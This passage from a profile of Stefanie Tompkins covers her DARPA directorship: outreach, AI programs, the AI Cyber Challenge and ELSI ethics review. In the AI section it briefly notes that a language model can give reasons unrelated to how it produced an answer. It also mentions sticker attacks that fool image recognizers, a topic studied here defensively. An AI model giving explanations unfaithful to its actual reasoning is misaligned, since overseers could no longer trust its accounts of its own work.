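SSITH was also closer to practical use. According to Tompkins, its researchers had worked with the chip designer Arm to build their protections into two Arm product lines, one for small embedded processors and one for high-performance chips. She said manufacturers make over 20 billion Arm processors a year, but did not say how many contained the new protections.

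Other programs in the statement ranged from nearly finished to barely begun. DARPA had launched PROTEUS, software that lets Marines try out battlefield tactics, in 2017. It had completed a five-day demonstration with a battalion in North Carolina and was about to move to the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. Researchers in Bridging the Gap Plus, a five-year program on spinal cord injury, had so far restored bowel function in cats, and the program was meant to end with demonstrations in human patients.

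### Supplies made on the spot

Tompkins had learned about the supply of critical minerals at Mines, and she told AFCEA that she was personally "passionate about supply chain innovation". She said that DARPA's program managers had already identified the problem and were working on it when she arrived. By her account, then, she was mostly backing their work, not imposing a favorite subject in the top-down way she warned against.

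Asked which three capabilities she would give troops at once, Tompkins first named freedom from supply chains, so that troops would have what they needed wherever they were. The other two were protection against cyberattacks and better medical protection. In August 2022 she described projects to draw water from very dry air, make medicines from local materials and convert garbage and plastics into food. Magnuson quoted her as saying, "We actually think that's possible and we're in the process of proving it."

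DARPA announced its Electronics Resurgence Initiative (ERI) in June 2017, partly because mergers among chip manufacturers had limited the military's access to advanced chips. Under Tompkins, the agency prepared a second round, ERI 2.0, to focus on manufacturing and on electronics for extreme environments.

### Looking for strangers

Tompkins told AFCEA that outreach was the achievement she was proudest of. After leaving Washington for Colorado in 2018, she had met brilliant people whose work could serve national security but who had no ties to the defense world. As director, she said, she worried most about "the person DARPA doesn't know about whose idea could change the world".

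DARPA had traditionally held a large gathering every few years and expected people to travel to it. In 2022 its staff travelled instead. DARPA (2022) announced six regional conferences, called DARPA Forward, to be held at research universities between August and December. The first, at Colorado State University, drew some 550 people in person or online. The second also drew hundreds, according to Washington State University's *DARPA Forward conference kicks off at WSU Pullman* (2022), and Tompkins told them that the agency's business model was "new people, new ideas, and big risks". Later conferences were in Ohio, Georgia, Texas and California. Tompkins also used the events to recruit, urging people from universities and industry to come and work at DARPA.

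A more permanent scheme, DARPAConnect, also began in 2022. DARPA created it for small businesses and educational institutions new to national security. To win a DARPA contract, these newcomers need to understand unfamiliar contract types, security rules and habits of thought, so DARPAConnect offers online lessons, advice and full-day events on these subjects. One lesson covers the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions that DARPA expects any proposal to answer, such as what the researchers are trying to do and who will care if they succeed. DARPAConnect also helps people find program managers who share their interests.

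Business North Carolina (2025) reported that about 250 people attended one DARPAConnect event in Greensboro. The scheme has outlasted Tompkins's directorship. DARPA's *Supporting Untapped Innovators* (2026) lists new events in Michigan in May 2026 and Colorado in November, plus a monthly 30-minute online briefing. Tompkins told AFCEA that the outreach had made "a significant difference" in DARPA's ability to reach people with great ideas. Attendance is only weak evidence for that. Comparing how many newcomers won contracts before and after the start of 2022 would give much better evidence.

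### Departure and return to Mines

Tompkins left in January 2025, after almost four years as director, as Donald Trump's second administration replaced Biden's. Her deputy, Rob McHenry, became acting director. He had been a program manager at DARPA from 2007 to 2012, when she was one too, and according to DARPA's *Rob McHenry*, he started an anti-ship missile program that the Navy later adopted. He had returned to the agency in September 2022.

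McHenry ran DARPA for about four months. Stephen Winchell took the oath as the 24th director on May 20, 2025, according to DARPA (2025). He came from the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, where he had led work on artificial intelligence and autonomy.

By then Tompkins was back in Colorado. Mines had announced in a February 11 press release that she would be its next provost (*Dr. Tompkins most recently served as 23rd director of U.S. Defense Advanced*, The Manila Times, 2025), and she started on May 12. Her predecessor, Richard Holz, had announced in summer 2024 that he would return to teaching and research in chemistry.

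Tompkins oversaw research during her first period at Mines. As provost, the university's chief academic officer, she is now responsible for the faculty, students and academic programs. Her office also manages enrollment, works to keep students from dropping out, and runs new facilities and programs for innovation and entrepreneurship.

Much has changed in Tompkins's area at Colorado School of Mines since she became provost. In 2026 the university announced a bachelor's degree in quantum systems engineering, which it called the nation's first, and guaranteed-admission agreements with a group of public schools and with Colorado Mountain College. It also appointed a new dean of energy and materials programs. A reorganization called Earth 2.0 created two interdisciplinary schools, one of them for minerals and subsurface energy, and a couple gave $4.5 million to endow the leadership of that school.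 A provost would normally help make such decisions, but it is hard to separate her part from that of others. The donors praised the university's direction under its president, Paul Johnson, and the faculty and staff carrying it out.

She was still provost as of at least mid-2026. Colorado School of Mines' *Leadership Team* page lists her alongside Mark Van Dyke, whom the university named vice president for research that June.

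Tompkins also sits on two outside boards. RAND's *Leadership* lists her, as of April 2026, among the trustees of the policy research organization, who oversee its use of resources and help with fundraising. Victoria Coleman, who briefly directed DARPA before her, is a trustee too. Tompkins is also on the board of Elevate Quantum, a technology hub backed by the US Department of Commerce, according to *Stefanie Tompkins*, a profile from NCWIT, an organization for women in computing. Mines, where she is provost, is one of the hub's partners.

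## Artificial intelligence and ethics during her directorship

DARPA was already spending heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) when Tompkins became director. In September 2018, while she was at Mines, it had announced AI Next, a multi-year investment of over $2 billion in new and existing programs. Under Tompkins, DARPA started two more efforts in 2023, AI Forward, a search for new directions in AI research, and the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition. In the same period, it developed a formal way to consider the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of its work.

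### AI Next and the third wave

In her April 2022 statement to the Senate, Tompkins said DARPA had more than 39 programs to advance AI and more than 60 others applying it, for example to share radio frequencies or to find and patch software flaws.

DARPA also tested ideas quickly through AI Exploration, which made awards of up to $1 million within 90 days for 18 months of work. By 2022 it had made 244 awards on more than 37 topics, worth at most $244 million in total, and the results had led to at least two significant research investments. Roughly one investment for every 18 topics is a reasonable return for a scheme meant to weed out bad ideas cheaply, though it would be poor for full programs.

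Tompkins described the history of AI as a series of waves. In the first, programmers wrote rules for machines to follow, and in the second, machines learned statistical patterns from data. DARPA was working toward a third wave, "contextual adaptation", which would include common sense and the ability to explain decisions. For example, a first-wave system for spotting tanks might follow a written description of a tank, while a second-wave system would learn from thousands of pictures. A third-wave system would also infer that a tank outside a museum is probably not a threat, and could explain why.

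Later progress achieved much of this goal with second-wave methods. Large language models learn statistically, by predicting the next fragment of text, and further training has made them good at using context and reasoning through long problems. Many experts did not expect this. In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, that he doubted larger models and more data would guarantee human-level intelligence and thought better algorithms would be critical. He also said he had never been less certain about the right technical approach (CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024).

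Explaining AI models' answers has proved harder. Turek's interviewer, Gregory Allen, pointed out that a language model can give a reason for its answer that has nothing to do with how it produced the answer. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for a DARPA-led program on understanding how AI models work inside (interpretability), controlling AI systems, and protecting them from attack. DARPA (2026) set out research challenges in AI security and reliability after a January workshop with eight leading AI companies.

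### Fewer labels and fewer false alarms

Tompkins told the senators about results from two programs she had inherited, one of which was Learning with Less Labeling. Image-recognition systems usually learned from pictures that people had labeled by hand, and those trained on commercial collections failed on military images, which are often noisy, damaged or taken with different sensors. The program's researchers had developed a technique that reduced the labeled data needed by a factor of 1,000, with a 10% loss of accuracy, and they were aiming for a factor of 1,000,000.

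If the usual method needed a billion labeled images, the new technique would need a million, still a thousand times the goal of 1,000. The loss of accuracy could also mean about twice as many mistakes. Tompkins didn't give the original accuracy, but a system that had been right 90% of the time would now be right 80% or 81% of the time, depending on how the researchers calculated the loss. Fewer labels don't necessarily mean less data, because a system can first learn from huge numbers of unlabeled images. General-purpose models trained in roughly this way can now recognize many objects from a few labeled examples or none, so the 2022 result is mainly of historical interest.

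The other program, SIGMA+, aimed to detect chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats in cities. In a three-month trial that ended in 2021, researchers put chemical and biological sensors in several Indianapolis police vehicles and recorded what was normally in the air. AI-supported algorithms then looked against that background for simulants, substances that stand in for dangerous chemicals. Tompkins reported that the trial cut nuisance alarms by 75%.

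The 75% cut in nuisance alarms is useful, since police officers will soon ignore a detector that keeps going off for no reason. But the cut doesn't show that the sensors detect real threats, because a detector that never went off would have no nuisance alarms either. Tompkins didn't say how many of the simulant releases the sensors caught, or how often nuisance alarms had gone off to begin with. If each of 200 police cars had one nuisance alarm a week, a 75% cut would still leave the city with 50 a week. The trial did show that the equipment could work in a police car, with results appearing on a tablet in real time.

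### AI Forward and the search for trustworthy systems

In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, who directed the Information Innovation Office, said the reason for AI Forward was that AI was delivering "extraordinary new capabilities" but was hard to make trustworthy, and researchers did not always understand why it worked. Turek later said his office's aim was "AI that we can bet our lives on", without that being foolish.

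One concern was that small physical changes can fool an AI system. Turek gave the example of a sticker that makes an image-recognition system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, or a tank for a school bus. Another DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, had built defenses against such tricks and released some of its tools publicly.

Fisher said in October 2023 that roughly 70% of DARPA's programs involved AI in some way. Turek gave about the same figure in March 2024, though he included autonomy. These figures count any use of AI, so they are a poor measure of how much DARPA spent on advancing it. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts the number of programs exploring and advancing AI techniques at more than 30.

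AI Forward began with two workshops in summer 2023, attended by about 200 people from companies, universities and government. DARPA wanted ideas on the theory of what AI can and cannot do, on engineering systems that work outside the laboratory, and on cooperation between people and machines. A panel of government experts chose the participants from written applications. DARPA did not allow observers, because earlier experience suggested that they made the participants disengage. The participants wrote about 800 ideas on sticky notes, narrowed them to 35, and presented those in three-page papers and ten-minute videos.

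One idea was to add friction to people's work with AI, so that they would think about its answers and not trust them just because they sound confident. A DARPA program called Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions has since explored this for chatbots. The difficulty is to slow people down enough that they think, but not so much that they switch to a chatbot without the friction.

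Fisher called the workshop format "wildly successful" and said that DARPA would launch three AI Explorations as a result, one more than planned. The direct result was modest, though program managers could also use the other ideas. AI Forward was mainly Fisher's project, and Tompkins contributed by running an agency in which an office director could start it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge had to build systems that could find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Anyone can inspect and reuse such software, and much critical infrastructure depends on it. According to AFCEA, Tompkins said the contest covered everything "from financial systems to public utilities".

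Perri Adams, a DARPA program manager, designed the competition. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the teams access to their language models, and in return could learn about a possible new use for them. DARPA offered millions of dollars in prizes to attract people who might not apply for an ordinary contract. According to Allen, no team had used machine learning in a similar contest in 2016. Turek guessed that the best systems this time would combine language models with older tools for symbolic reasoning about code.

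The final took place in August 2025, seven months after Tompkins left. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs and scored each system on how many it found and patched. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize with a system that combined language models with older tools. Together, the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws, which are the best evidence that the systems were useful outside the contest, since planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

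### Can anyone foresee the consequences?

Tompkins spoke about ethics from her first year as director. She told Brook that people at the forefront of technology "really, really want to think about" its ethical and societal implications. She said, in Brook's paraphrase, that no technology is inherently evil and that what matters is how people use it. Her examples were mustard gas, which led to chemotherapy, and the internet, which led to social media and its harms. Asked about the burden of such work, she said that it was "not easy" and "wasn't meant to be easy."

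In July 2024 Tompkins said she thought the unintended consequences of generative AI were as hard to predict as those of the internet had been. Many predictions about ARPANET, the DARPA network that preceded the internet, were remarkably good, she said, and people had even foreseen online gaming, but "they never imagined social media", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024). She had earlier told AFCEA that the greatest threats arise where uncertainty is greatest, and that misuse of AI could be "quite damaging", including through its effects on society and on economic assumptions. She also expected AI to bring immense benefits.

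If these views are right that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that nobody can foresee how people will use it, an ethics review before the technology exists might be a waste of time.

Tompkins answered that research programs can produce facts for the people who will later have to make decisions. She told her audience in 2024 that policymakers often know too little about a new technology and respond in extreme ways, such as accepting it as it is or banning it. She said DARPA's programs should give them "the information they need to actually craft policy". Earlier, according to NSI's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins Kick-off for the New SMA Series* (2022), a summary of a talk on neurotechnology, she passed on a committee's advice to consider ELSI throughout a program, state concerns publicly, review them regularly and keep talking to the public.

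A DARPA program on silent submarine propulsion shows how this can work. *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* (Crootof, 2024) describes the program's drive, which uses magnets to push seawater. Nobody knew how far its magnetic field would extend or whether it would disturb sea life, so the program manager planned research to find out. The manager had to recognize an unknown that the program could measure, but did not have to predict anything about society.

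The internet is a much harder case because ARPANET connected only four computers at the end of 1969. No one could have learned by measuring it what billions of people would do with social media decades later. Tompkins's answer therefore works better for physical and technical effects than for the social and economic effects of AI that worried her.

The claim that no technology is inherently evil is also less of an obstacle to review than it seems, because design makes some uses easier than others, and designers can change it without knowing everything that will happen. In the podcast *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024), Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who became DARPA's first ELSI Visiting Scholar, argued that technology is often not neutral, since a toaster and a gun can both be weapons but the gun makes a much better one. Mustard gas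 supports her point, because its makers designed it to injure people, even though the chemistry behind it had a good use.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, was more optimistic about prediction. In June 2023 it responded to a DARPA request for advice with *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk*. The paper recommended estimating the probability that an adversary would steal, copy or misuse each technology, and the harm that would follow. DARPA could then use these estimates to favor defensive technologies and try to develop them before offensive ones. The institute cited evidence that one hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by about 14% over a year.

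That evidence mostly concerns questions whose answers become known fairly soon, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted social media in 1969. The institute partly allowed for this by recommending short-term forecasts, which DARPA could check and learn from before trusting longer-term ones. Its more serious warning was that program managers, though they know their technology best, may feel pressure to play down the risks of programs they are promoting. That is a good reason to bring in outsiders at DARPA, where Tompkins wanted to protect the managers' freedom.

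### What ELSI required of a program

DARPA had considered these questions long before Tompkins became director. In 2010 it asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to develop a framework for the ethics of research with military uses. Its gene-editing program Safe Genes later brought people together to write a code of ethics for research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. The Congressional Research Service has listed how DARPA handles such concerns as an issue for Congress.

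Under Tompkins, DARPA began trying to do this systematically. Its *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023) asked outside experts how to assess risks, meet ethical standards and share benefits fairly. Tompkins called what followed the "Year of ELSI", and Crootof started work at the agency around the beginning of 2024.

Crootof created an assessment for programs that DARPA had not yet approved. The program's team met at least once with an adviser, ideally an outside expert on the subject, and kept a record of the discussion. They first discussed issues that would arise during the program, such as rules on animal research or the approval a medical device would eventually need. Then they assumed the technology worked and asked who would use it, who would gain or suffer, how it could go wrong, and how someone might turn it into a weapon. They also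 compared the risks of building it with those of not building it. The adviser could recommend new measures of success, a workshop with the people affected, or a talk with DARPA's lawyers.

By July 2024, Crootof said, the assessment was becoming standard across all programs, though the six technical offices were still working out where it fitted into their procedures. She said it would be a failure if people filled in the worksheet and then forgot about it. She described the adviser's conclusions as recommendations, so a program manager could presumably ignore them.

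Her best evidence that such advice helps came from a program she had advised before joining DARPA, apparently one on urban reconnaissance with partly autonomous systems. DARPA had planned to have one track of the program use the ethics group's suggestions and another work without them, but it abandoned the comparison because engineers on both tracks wanted the suggestions. They regarded changes such as a clearer, less biasing interface as simply good engineering. The team that adopted the most suggestions was the only one to meet all its technical goals, and the program stayed on schedule.

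This is encouraging for a director who cared about speed, but it is weak evidence. DARPA dropped the comparison, so there was no control group, and a strong team may both welcome advice and meet its goals without one causing the other. The case also doesn't show what happens when an ethical concern would make a system slower, more expensive or less effective. Crootof herself thought early review could never be enough. She argued that accidents would still happen in war and that international law needed a way to compensate all the civilians harmed, even when nobody had broken the law.

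### ASIMOV and autonomous weapons

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is a DARPA research program, managed by T. J. Klausutis, that tries to measure how ethically an autonomous weapon would behave. It is separate from the ELSI process, which assesses the effects of DARPA's programs, although DARPA's *ASIMOV* says that an ELSI group advises the program.

The program's researchers are developing software that generates many versions of a military scenario, with increasing ethical difficulty. They want to use these to create benchmarks for how hard a situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. The program does not build weapons or the algorithms that control them, according to DARPA (2024). Seven organizations had contracts by December 2024, including the weapons makers Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab, and the University of New South Wales. *ASU researchers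 awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025) announced Arizona State University's role as a partner of the University of New South Wales.

Klausutis said he didn't know whether the goal was possible. A shared scale could help engineers and critics of autonomous weapons discuss the same thing, as Crootof hoped. But following the commander's intent is central to the program, so a high score would not by itself show that an attack was right. Some of the companies helping to design the test might also want their own products to pass it one day.

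Tompkins herself said little about autonomous weapons. In her AFCEA interview, she came closest when she said that new efforts might focus on "ethics questions related to autonomous systems". She took no position in that interview, her Senate statement or her interview with Brook on whether machines should be allowed to kill without human approval, and she didn't discuss the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI. Her silence in these three sources is weak evidence of what she thought, because she also spoke elsewhere, including on DARPA's podcast episode *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024).

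### ELSI after Tompkins

DARPA intended to continue the ELSI effort. Its *Visiting Scholar Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications* (2024) advertised a second one-year post starting in December 2024 or January 2025, and the agency was interviewing candidates by July 2024. It is unclear whether anyone took the job, or whether new programs still had to go through the assessment in 2025 and 2026.

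DARPA's *Biological Technologies* (2025), a call for research proposals, lists scientific merit, relevance to the agency's mission, and realistic costs and schedules as its criteria, but not ELSI. DARPA may still have been assessing ELSI, because it did so internally before approving a program, whereas these criteria apply to proposals from outside teams. The technical work on reliable AI continued with the 2026 workshop for AI companies.
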